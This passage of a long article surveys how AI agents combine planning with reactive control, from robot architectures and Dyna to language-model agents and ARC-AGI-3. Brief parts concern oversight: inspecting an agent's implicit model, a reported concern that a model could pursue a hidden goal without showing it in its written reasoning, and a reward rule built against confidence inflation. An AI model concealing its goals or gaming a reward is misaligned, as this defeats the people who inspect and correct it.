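With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.043 at n = 51, compared with 0.105 from the original theorem. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the bound never falls below 0.031, and the original bound is better for very long goals. The procedure compares the agent's answers with the true probability before it issues a certificate, so it can only certify that an agent understands transitions that people have already measured.

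### What counts as planning

These results make it harder to define planning by mechanism or by behaviour alone. If planning requires a separate model and a programmed search, DRC doesn't plan, although it extends routes, finds obstacles and backtracks much as a search program would. A definition by mechanism can include DRC if it accepts learned mechanisms, as Bush and colleagues' test does. Researchers then have to find the mechanism, which took several years for DRC, a fairly small network.

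Behavioural definitions of planning are easier to apply but can be misleading. The chess networks that play without search show one of Guez and colleagues' signs of planning, because they handle positions they have never seen, but not another, because they can't use extra thinking time. Under the theorem, an agent's behaviour can prove that it has information about its environment without showing how it uses that information.

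It is therefore useful to distinguish having a model from planning with one, and explicit models from implicit ones. MuZero has an explicit model, its dynamics function. DRC's model is implicit in its weights, and the network uses it to plan. The enormous table contains a model only in the sense that an observer could infer one from its entries.

### Inspecting agents

An implicit model could help people check what an agent will do. Richens and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI safe require an accurate model of the environment, so that people can test an agent's plans before it carries them out. People may not have such a model in areas where agents outperform them. The theorem provides a way to extract one from the agent, with a guarantee that becomes stronger as the agent handles longer goals. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company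 kept the network's weights private.

The procedure estimates how the environment really works. But if the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs about the environment, asking the same questions recovers those beliefs instead. An inspector could then look for mistakes in them.

The number of questions required is a serious obstacle. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 250 attempts per goal, an efficient search for the switching point takes about eight questions per transition, or about 16,000 in total. The number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states, so questioning an agent about every transition in a building or a computer system would be impossible. The guarantee also assumes that the agent is really pursuing the goals it receives, and an inspector may not be able to assume this.

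Reading plans from inside a network avoids most of these questions, but it requires access to the network and a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues knew that routes for boxes would matter in Sokoban, but it is much less clear what to look for in a language model. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned that a model able to plan internally could pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size, and few open tools can yet trace it in models with more than 8 billion parameters.

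## How planners and reactive controllers are combined

DRC learned to plan inside a single network, but engineers usually put planning and reacting into separate parts of a system or separate stages of its training. These designs differ mainly in what one part or stage provides to the other.

| Arrangement | What passes between the parts | Does the agent look ahead when it acts? |
|---|---|---|
| A planner sets goals for a controller | Goals, and reports of success or failure | Yes, but only now and then |
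| A model provides practice for a policy | Simulated experience | No |
| A planner teaches a policy | Examples of good choices | Only if the planner stays switched on |
| A policy proposes actions and a model checks them | Candidate actions and their predicted results | Yes, at every step |
| The agent decides when to plan | Estimates of how much planning would help | Sometimes |

### A slow planner and a fast controller

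A robot has to swerve around a chair within a fraction of a second, while working out a route may take much longer. By the 1990s several robotics groups had independently settled on running the two jobs in separate layers. Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described their common design in a 1998 paper, *On Three-Layer Architectures*:

- The controller links sensors to motors through simple behaviours, such as following a wall. It has little or no memory.
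- The sequencer decides which behaviour should run now, using a memory of what has happened so far.
- The deliberator makes plans. It can be slow because the other two layers keep running in the meantime.

In the maze, the deliberator could use a map to set two goals, reaching the junction and then reaching the end of the left arm. The sequencer would translate the first goal into "follow the corridor until three sides are open", and the controller would keep the robot from hitting the walls. If the robot slipped in the corridor, it could still reach the junction, because the instruction doesn't depend on the number of steps taken.

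Lower layers also have to send information to higher ones. Gat argued that designers should build behaviours that detect their own failures, rather than try to build behaviours that never fail. If a wall-following behaviour reports that it has lost the wall, the sequencer can try something else or request a new plan.

NASA tested a related design, Remote Agent, on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. On the second day, the plan was sound, but a timing error left parts of the executive waiting for each other, so it failed to switch off the engine when the plan required. Engineers ended the test and ran a six-hour version three days later, which completed the remaining objectives.

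Robots of the 2020s use neural networks for the layers. Helix, which the company Figure introduced in 2025, has a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that processes camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. It sends a list of numbers to a controller with 80 million parameters, which adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each list it receives. In January 2026 Figure added a third network below these two, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

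Figure trained Helix's two original networks together, so training determined the meaning of the numbers that the upper network passes to the lower one. Engineers can't read these numbers as they could read a command such as "reach the junction", which makes it harder to find out which layer caused a mistake. The upper network turns images and instructions into guidance, but it may not be a planner, because the design doesn't require it to predict and compare the results of different actions.

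A layered system also depends on goals that the controller can reach. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner benefited from nearby targets, but an expert supplied them. An upper layer has to find its own targets, and its model may leave out details that affect the controller, such as whether the robot fits through a gap.

### Practice inside a model

An agent can also do its planning between decisions, so that it can act immediately when the time comes. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990 and described further in 1991, uses a model to give a learner extra practice. A version called Dyna-Q repeats the following loop:

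1. Observe the state s and choose an action a, usually the one with the highest stored value.
2. Carry out a and observe the reward r and the next state s'.
3. Update Q(s,a) with the Q-learning rule.
4. Record in the model that a in s led to r and s'.
5. Pick a state and action at random from those already tried, look up the recorded result, and update the stored value as if the move had just happened. Do this n times.

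Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at the exit and has just completed its first direct run through the maze. Only Q(L1,left) has a value, and the model contains five moves. The value reaches S once the background updates have covered the moves from J, C2, C1 and S in that order, with any others in between. Each of the four takes five updates on average, so the total is about 20 updates and no real moves. The plain Q-learner needed four more runs. In a larger maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent without background updates took about 25 runs to reach its best performance, while one with 50 updates per move took three.

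*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes Dyna as a way around the trade-off between learning time and decision time. Dyna can learn from few real examples and still decide quickly, if its model is accurate and it has enough spare time to practise.

Practice with an outdated model can reinforce a mistake. If a tunnel to the exit opens on the left of S, Dyna-Q's model still predicts that going left leads into a wall, and every background update keeps the estimated value of that move low. When Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut in one of their mazes, Dyna-Q never found it. Adding a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried recently solves this problem.

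Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the same idea to camera images. Its training alternates between three activities:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the agent stores what happens.
2. A model learns from the stored sequences to compress each image into an internal state, and to predict the next internal state and the reward.
3. Starting from internal states in the stored sequences, the policy chooses actions and the model predicts their results for 15 steps. The agent uses these imagined sequences to improve its policy and a value function.

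The imagined sequences contain no images, so they take little compute to produce. They are kept short to limit the buildup of errors, and the value function estimates the rewards that would follow. With the usual settings of DreamerV3, each update imagines about 15 steps from each of about 1,000 stored moments, or about 15,000 steps in total. When the agent acts, it computes its current internal state and follows the policy without comparing possible futures.

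A mistake in the model can affect Dreamer for longer than it would affect a planner. Correcting a planner's model improves its next plan, but Dreamer's policy has already learned from the mistake and needs more training to correct it.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, extends this approach to language-model agents. Its model takes the history of a task and an agent's latest action, such as a terminal command, and writes the text the environment would return. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including search engines, terminals and phone apps. An agent can then practise in the simulation instead of on a real computer or website.

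The team trained agents with 35 billion parameters in this way and tested them in real environments:

| Test | Before practice | After simulated practice |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital tasks) | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon (using several applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon, with instructions for the simulator | 32.4 | 36.1 |
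| MCPMark (using online tools and databases) | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| MCPMark, with instructions for the simulator | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web), with instructions for the simulator | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. When the team replaced the simulator with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model without the special training, the Claw-Eval score rose only to 66.7 and the QwenClawBench score didn't improve. For tool use, even the specialised simulator helped little until the team gave it instructions for each task. These described hidden facts, such as the contents of a database, and faults to introduce, such as errors and incomplete results. The instructions made the simulation more accurate and the practice harder, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

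For web searches, the team had the simulator invent worlds, such as one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. Inventing facts also gets around a weakness of the simulator, whose predicted search results scored only 37.8 out of 100 when the team compared them with real ones.

Agents that practised in these worlds scored 50.3 on WideSearch, while agents trained for the same number of steps with a real search engine scored 45.6. However, the simulated search engine was designed to give incomplete answers in its summaries, so the agents learned to open more pages. Their page requests rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while requests by the agents trained with real search fell to 1.5. The advantage may therefore come from harder practice, which a modified real search engine could perhaps also provide.

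### A planner as a teacher

Dyna and Dreamer use a model to produce experience, and the policy then works out which actions were good. A planner can instead show the policy what to do. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber gave the name expert iteration to a method they published in 2017, in which a planner and a policy improve each other:

1. The planner searches for good moves in many positions, using the policy to decide which moves to examine.
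2. The policy learns to choose the moves that the search preferred.
3. The planner searches again with the improved policy.

One program that combines a planner with a reactive controller plays Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, it won about three quarters of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

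AlphaZero's training follows the same principle. The program plays against itself and runs 800 simulations of its tree search before each move. For every position s, it stores the share of simulations π(a) that chose each move a, together with the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts its network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

where v is the network's predicted result and p(a) is the probability its policy gives to move a. The formula also includes a small penalty for large weights. The first term makes the network better at judging positions, and the second makes its policy more like the search.

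At the junction in the earlier maze example, the policy gave left a probability of 0.2, but about 80% of the 1,000 simulations went left. The second term is then −(0.8 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.8) ≈ 1.33. Training lowers it to its minimum of about 0.50 by raising the policy's probability for left to 0.8. The next search starts from this better policy and can spend more of its simulations on the left arm.

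AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Braun's much weaker chess program needed only a single machine. A policy trained to imitate a search usually still performs worse on its own than the search does, as AlphaGo Zero's did, because a fixed amount of computation can't reproduce everything that a long search finds.

The policy learns only from positions that come up in its games, so it can also play badly in unfamiliar ones. KataGo, a Go program trained by a similar loop, plays far better than the best human players, but in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent led KataGo to build a circular group of stones and then captured the group. Even with search, KataGo didn't respond to the threat until too late, and human players learned to use the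 same tactic.

Patsantzis's controller also learned from a planner, but its rules did not improve the planner in turn.

### Checking an action before taking it

Teaching takes place before the agent acts, but a model can also check each action just before the agent takes it. Language-model agents are a good comparison because their standard method has no separate check. In ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the language model writes a thought, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats. The program around the model, called the harness, runs this loop. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent that wrote thoughts solved 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the same model without them.

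Researchers disagree about whether this is planning. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes ReAct as a method that always plans. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual way of running language-model agents on long tasks "fundamentally reactive". A thought such as "the mug is probably in the kitchen, so I should look there" contains a prediction, but ReAct doesn't require the model to predict the results of several actions and compare them.

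WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds this comparison for agents that use websites:

1. A language model looks at the current page and proposes several actions.
2. For each action, the language model describes the page it would expect to see next.
3. It scores how much closer that page would bring the agent to its goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and starts again.

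With GPT-4o as the language model, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of the tasks in VisualWebArena, a collection of simulated websites. An agent that simply chose an action at each step completed 17.6%. A tree search that tried actions on the websites themselves completed about 26%, but it has to undo the actions it rejects, which may be impossible once it has sent a message or placed an order.

The checks take extra time. With three candidates and a separate request for each step, WebDreamer needs seven requests (one for proposals, three for predictions and three for scores), where a simple agent needs one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a separate simulator may not match the policy it is supposed to help. No check can help if all the proposals are bad, which was the main problem when Alrasheed and colleagues gave their robot unfamiliar objects and motions.

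Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to check its own plans. Before each action, the model writes a short description of the predicted outcome, a few keywords for the main events, and an estimated probability that its plan will succeed. They first fine-tuned the model on examples in the right format. Its forecasts were then convincing but often wrong, and its average score on a set of search tasks fell slightly, from 38.2 to 37.4.

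Their solution was to teach prediction earlier, in three stages:

1. They added summaries of what happened later to a large collection of recorded agent runs, and trained the model to write each summary from the information available at that point. The collection contained about 200 billion tokens.
2. They fine-tuned the model to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward successful actions and accurate forecasts.

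In the third stage, the model earns a reward when its keywords match later events. Its reward for the probability q is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. If a plan succeeds 60% of the time, the model earns the most on average by forecasting 60%. This matters because the training also rewards actions that come with high confidence, so a model that could raise its confidence freely could earn reward without acting any better.

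The average search score after reinforcement learning depended on the combination of stages:

| Early training | Writes forecasts before acting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | No | 46.1 |
| Ordinary recordings | Yes | 47.0 |
| Recordings with summaries of the future | No | 45.2 |
| Recordings with summaries of the future | Yes | 49.1 |
| Recordings with summaries of the future | Yes, with rewards for accurate forecasts | 50.6 |

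Learning to predict therefore helped only when the model also output its predictions. The model has 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The model normally forecasts one plan at a time, so it can detect a poor plan but does not search through alternatives.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a similar experiment without a required format. The team trained an agent only to predict what environments would return, then tested it on real tasks without further training. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. The predictions in its Terminal-Bench reasoning were correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

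One task was to set up a mailing list on an email server that kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the agent predicted that changing how the server routed messages would be enough, and it tried variations of this until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before checking the routing. The agent added the address to the list of known recipients, and the messages went through.

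Prediction training doesn't always help. When Paglieri and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded games, training it to predict the game's responses as well lowered its scores and made it forget more of what it already knew. They used only 1,024 games, so the amount and variety of the data may explain why prediction didn't help here.

### Deciding when to plan

Planning every action wastes time when the right choice is obvious. An agent that can either plan or use a stored response needs a way to choose between them, and researchers call this choice arbitration. Much of the theory comes from attempts to explain how animals switch between deliberate choices and habits.

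Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses whichever method is more certain about an action's value. The two methods are uncertain for different reasons:

- A planner is uncertain when it has little experience of the environment. Its calculations are also imperfect, because it has to skip some possible futures, and this adds error with every step of search.
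- Stored values need no search, but they take longer to learn. News of a reward reaches earlier actions only gradually, as in the Q-learning example.

Early in training, planning is more reliable because it can immediately apply each new piece of experience to every action it affects. After long practice, stored values become more reliable for actions far from the reward, where planning takes several steps of search. Suppose that in the maze the error variance of the stored values eventually settles at 0.015, while the planner's is 0.01 at L1, next to the exit, and grows by 0.01 with each further step of search. The agent would then plan at L1 but use stored values at J and all earlier positions.

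Experiments with rats fit this pattern. Rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want only after long training. Even then, their final action, going to the place where the food arrives, still depends on whether they want the food. Lever pressing and other earlier actions also still depend on this when rats have two different actions for two kinds of food, which fits the theory because each action then gets less practice.

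People think harder when more is at stake, which certainty alone can't explain. Kool and colleagues describe a game in which each round begins at one of two starting points, both of which lead to the same two planets. After finding a large reward on one planet, a planner would return there next round even from the other starting point, but an agent that stores a separate value for each choice at each starting point would not. The researchers use this difference to estimate how much a player relies on planning.

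In some rounds, all rewards were five times as large, and people planned more. In an older version of the game, where planning earns no more than habit, larger rewards made no difference. People were therefore not simply following a rule to think harder whenever more money was involved. Kool and colleagues conclude that the brain weighs the benefit of planning against its cost:

plan if k × (expected reward with planning − expected reward without it) > cost of planning

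Whether an agent should plan depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. Suppose an agent at a junction can either plan or toss a coin, and tossing a coin adds two moves on average. Planning deducts 5 points from its score. If each move deducts 1 point, the agent should toss the coin, because planning would save only 2 points on average. If each move deducts 5 points, planning saves 10 and is worthwhile. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so a rule based only on uncertainty would treat them the same.

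Applying the formula requires estimating how much a plan would improve the result, which can take as much effort as making the plan. Deciding whether to make that estimate raises the same problem. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain instead learns from experience how much reward each method usually brings in a given task, and subtracts a fixed penalty for planning. An artificial agent could do the same by keeping a running average of reward for each method, but these averages would be of little use in a task it had never tried.

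The division into two systems may be too simple. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that more sophisticated learning without a model can look like planning, and that planning with a wrong model can look like habit. People also plan when they are not making a choice, such as after a reward or while resting, much as Dyna does. Daw also suggests that finding a route and pressing a lever for food may rely on different mechanisms, even if both use a model.

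Planning and habit can also work together within a single decision. In a method that Kuperwajs and colleagues call "plan-until-habit", the agent searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values to estimate what would follow. MuZero combines search and values in a similar way. The agent has to decide how far to look ahead, and if it looks ahead zero steps, its choice is purely habitual.

Paglieri and colleagues studied when language-model agents should make a new plan. In their framework, a new plan is worthwhile if the expected gain in reward outweighs the tokens the model writes, the delay, and the disruption from changing plans too often. Each plan is a short text that stays in the agent's memory until the agent replaces it. It may describe a goal without predicting what each action will do.

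Their main test was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They compared a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had no special training, with versions of a smaller model:

| Agent | When it writes a plan | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion parameters, no training on the game | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
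| 70 billion parameters, no training on the game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion parameters, examples then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion parameters, examples then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

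Planning at every step took about 69 times as many tokens as never planning and barely improved the score. In a second test, where the agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network, the agent that always planned backtracked most often and seems to have kept changing its plan. The best planning frequency depended on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network when it planned once at the start or not at all, probably because the task was easy for it.

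Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since models tended to plan either always or never. The team therefore had the larger model play 1,024 games, planning every two to 12 steps, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the results. The smaller model then scored 0.343, compared with 0.286 for a version fine-tuned on the same actions without the plans. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 0.387 and 0.298. More than half of the final difference therefore came from fine-tuning on the plans, before the agent had learned from its own rewards when to plan.

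With practice, the agent also needed less written planning. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized it for each token in a plan, it planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent's policy learns to produce some of the actions that once required a plan, much as rats form habits after long training.

The agent was still limited by the quality of its plans. Another language model judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason to replace another 41%. The agent never collected a diamond, the game's hardest goal, on its own, but it did so after about 20 attempts when a person wrote the plans.

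## What novel environments demand of an agent

The agents that combine planning with reacting usually work in environments that resemble their training. Patsantzis's claim that an agent needs both abilities concerns a harder situation, in which it has to act on its own somewhere new. The paper gives the reasons only briefly, but they amount to an argument with two premises:

1. A newcomer has no adequate model of its environment, so it must at first act without one.
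2. Acting without a model is costly and doesn't reach distant goals, so the newcomer must build a model and plan with it.

Patsantzis's experiment doesn't test the conclusion, because no agent switched between the solver, which always had a full map, and the controller, which never had one. Patsantzis leaves for future work an agent that combines the two, which should one day guide a robot on survey missions.

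### How much a newcomer lacks

The first premise is true if "adequate" means complete. Patsantzis's solver has general rules for the four moves, but it can't plan without the coordinates and contents of the cells, which nobody can give it in a new building.

An agent can still plan with an incomplete model. A frontier-based exploration robot plans its route through the cells it has already seen, and R-max plans from its first move by assuming that any untried action yields the maximum reward. Both always act with a model, so a novel environment requires an agent to take some actions whose results it can't predict, but doesn't require it to choose actions without a model.

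A planner can't aim for something its model has no way to represent. A map can mark a cell as unexplored, so a planner can aim to reach it. But if the model contains only cells and moves, the planner can't aim to open a door, because the model represents neither the door nor the action of opening it.

### A door the planner doesn't know about

*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that has to turn on a light at the end of a row of cells. The robot can plan with skills for moving left, moving right and using the switch, but closed doors block the row and the planner's model doesn't include doors. The robot has to discover the two low-level actions that open a door.

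Replanning doesn't help, because the model still predicts that moving right will work. (The maze agent with a false entry for C1 got stuck in the same way.) The robot therefore gets a second policy, which Li and colleagues call a bridge policy, and alternates between the two:

1. The robot follows its plan and checks whether each skill had the predicted effect. If a skill fails, the bridge policy takes over.
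2. The bridge policy chooses among the robot's skills, its low-level actions and a special action called CallPlanner.
3. CallPlanner makes a new plan from the current state and follows it until the robot reaches the goal, gets stuck again or runs out of time.

The bridge policy learns by a method related to DQN. It receives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. Everything the planner does after a CallPlanner counts as a single action, which makes the learning problem much shorter. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so opening a door and then calling the planner, which takes three actions, is worth 0.8² = 0.64. If the policy had to finish the task itself, in a row of 20 cells with a door after the first, it would need two actions for the door, 19 moves and one use of the switch. The reward would then be worth 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.009, and the policy would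 have to find the whole sequence by chance before it received any reward.

The same reward trains the policy to return control to the planner at the right time. Calling the planner while the door is still shut wastes an action, and continuing to act after the door is open delays the reward.

Li and colleagues compared this robot with one that only planned and one that only learned, in the row of cells and in two other simulated settings. In one of these, the robot crosses up to 25 rooms connected by doors. In the other, it makes coffee but has to turn the jug before grasping it. The planner kept replanning and stayed stuck, while the learner had to learn every task from scratch. The combined robot needed much less experience than the learner and outperformed both. In the row and in the rooms, its performance levelled off after about 150 practice runs.

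Without CallPlanner, the policy could still learn to cross a grid of four rooms, because the grid was small enough for it to learn the entire route. In larger tests, it got past the first door but then got stuck. With CallPlanner, the robot could handle several doors in a row by using the same short policy at each one.

This is good evidence that an agent does better with both abilities when its model is right about nearly everything and wrong about one obstacle. It supports the second premise less well, because the robot never builds a model. It starts with a hand-written one, which still lacks the door at the end. The robot therefore has to get stuck at every door before opening it, and it can't compare a short route through three doors with a longer route through none. Other researchers have added newly learned skills to the planner's model, which would make that comparison possible.

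The 150 practice runs can also amount to a lot of experience. Each run lasted up to 100 steps, so the total could reach 15,000 steps, even though the door can be opened in two. The simulator reset the scene between runs, which a robot alone in a new building can't do.

Li and colleagues point out further limits. One bridge policy has to handle every kind of surprise, and its ε-greedy exploration suits only short recoveries. The policy also observes only the nearest object the robot can interact with, which is the door in this case but could be anything in a cluttered kitchen. They didn't compare their robot directly with earlier ones that try to rejoin their original plan and earn rewards for progress along it. Those robots might learn faster on complicated tasks, but they would be tied to a plan that may be poor now that the obstacle is there.

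### Games without instructions

Li and colleagues' robot was given its goal and most of the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests agents without giving them either. Its 135 small games each appear as a grid of up to 64 × 64 coloured cells. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, the games are turn-based: the agent sends an action, the game returns one or more pictures of the grid, and nothing else happens until the next action. Nobody tells the agent what the colours mean, what the actions do or how to win.

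The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of the games, and it keeps 55 in a semi-private set and 55 in a fully private one. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation doesn't regard scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games.

Finishing a level isn't enough for a good score. The agent also has to finish it in few actions, compared with people who were new to the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the formula for a level:

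score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns nothing extra. If the baseline for the eight-cell maze were seven moves, a run of 76 moves, the average for an agent that moves at random, would score 0.8%. In Patsantzis's mazes, with the solver's 816 steps as the baseline, the controller's 3,943 steps would score about 4%.

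Only actions in the game count against the score, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one. This favours planners, which can predict the result of a move without losing points by trying it.

A forum user, momom2, objects that the formula penalizes below-human performance quadratically for no reason, gives the hardest levels more weight, and uses a noisy human baseline. The first objection matters most for low scores. An agent that completed every level with three times the human number of actions would score 11%, which looks like near-total failure.

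A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People lose points if they are slower than the median or give up on a level.

### From under 1% to 100%

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues give 0.51% as the best verified score at the March launch. By November, several models scored close to 100%. The dates and most of the later figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports the last three models' standard-harness scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, using results the foundation released on 4 December.

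| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

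The two columns of scores differ in what the model retains from one turn to the next. With the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games. In July they found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

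The rules of a new game are hidden even when the whole grid is visible, so an agent that forgets what it has concluded about them has to keep working it out again. But memory doesn't account for the whole rise in scores, since the best score on the standard harness alone rose from 30% to 63% between July and September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved and at its highest effort setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved. Brute-force programs still do, but the leading models tend to either fail at a game or, once they understand how it works, play it about as efficiently as a person.

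### Notes and programs that predict

Astra's notes give some idea of how it manages this. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Another lists a sequence of changes to two mechanisms and the length each part should have after each step. ARC Prize describes the result as a symbolic world model.

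The notes alone don't quite prove planning in the strict sense. They show that Astra represented the state and wrote down sequences of actions in advance, but not whether it had predicted and compared several alternatives. A separate test, in which Astra could write and run programs, provides better evidence. Astra made its own tools for each game, including simulations, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the patrols' movements. A fourth compared its predictions with what the game showed. A program that predicts where a patrol will be after a move the agent hasn't made is a model in the narrow sense, and Astra had built it from scratch in an unfamiliar game.

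Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues designed, requires this way of working. The language model first has to decide what the coloured cells represent, which the team calls state grounding. In the maze, it would have to turn a picture into something like "the agent is at J and there is a wall above it". It then writes the effects of each action as an executable program, tests it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. If a new observation contradicts the program, the model revises both the program and the plan.

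With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. The comparison slightly overstates Schema's advantage because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. But these reruns probably don't explain most of the 57-point gain over 38.3%.

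### Is the model what makes the difference?

If the second premise is true, agents that explore without a model should do badly at these games. The best test so far is a 2025 preview of the benchmark. *The Game I Cannot Play* (2026), a blog post, reports that none of the top three systems used a language model. It puts the winner, an image network that explored systematically, more than 12 percentage points ahead of the leading language models, which scored below 1%. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%, and the third system had no neural network.

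At that point, structured exploration did much better than a language model meant to reason about the game, but it still left most of the games unsolved. The winner relied on brute force, trying actions that changed the picture, and its approach failed when the organisers began to score efficiency.

Two of these three systems also had a model of sorts. Blind Squirrel built a graph of the pictures it had seen and the actions that connected them, and the third system used the same kind of graph to explore. In a deterministic game, such a graph is a table of remembered transitions, much like the one in Dyna-Q. An agent can use it to return to any picture it has seen, but not to predict anything about a picture it hasn't seen. A rule such as "left moves the player one cell unless there is a wall" does allow such predictions. Astra may therefore differ from these systems less in having a model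 than in having one that generalises.

Removing the world model from an agent that plays well would be more informative. The closest comparison is between harnesses that require a world model and one that doesn't. PRO-LONG, the harness in which Astra wrote its game-specific tools, keeps the full history in an external log and lets the agent retrieve the parts it needs. Strands Agents, a software project whose own harness builds on this work, reports that PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another harness dedicated to world models, while using between a quarter and a sixth as many tokens. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first prize in the paper contest that ended in December, likewise let an agent search a complete record of its observations and actions.

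An agent evidently doesn't need instructions to build a model, but that doesn't mean it acts without one. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, and the tools Astra made in PRO-LONG included simulations and planners. When a harness no longer includes instructions to build a model, a capable language model may well write one anyway, or keep one in its reasoning where nobody can see it.

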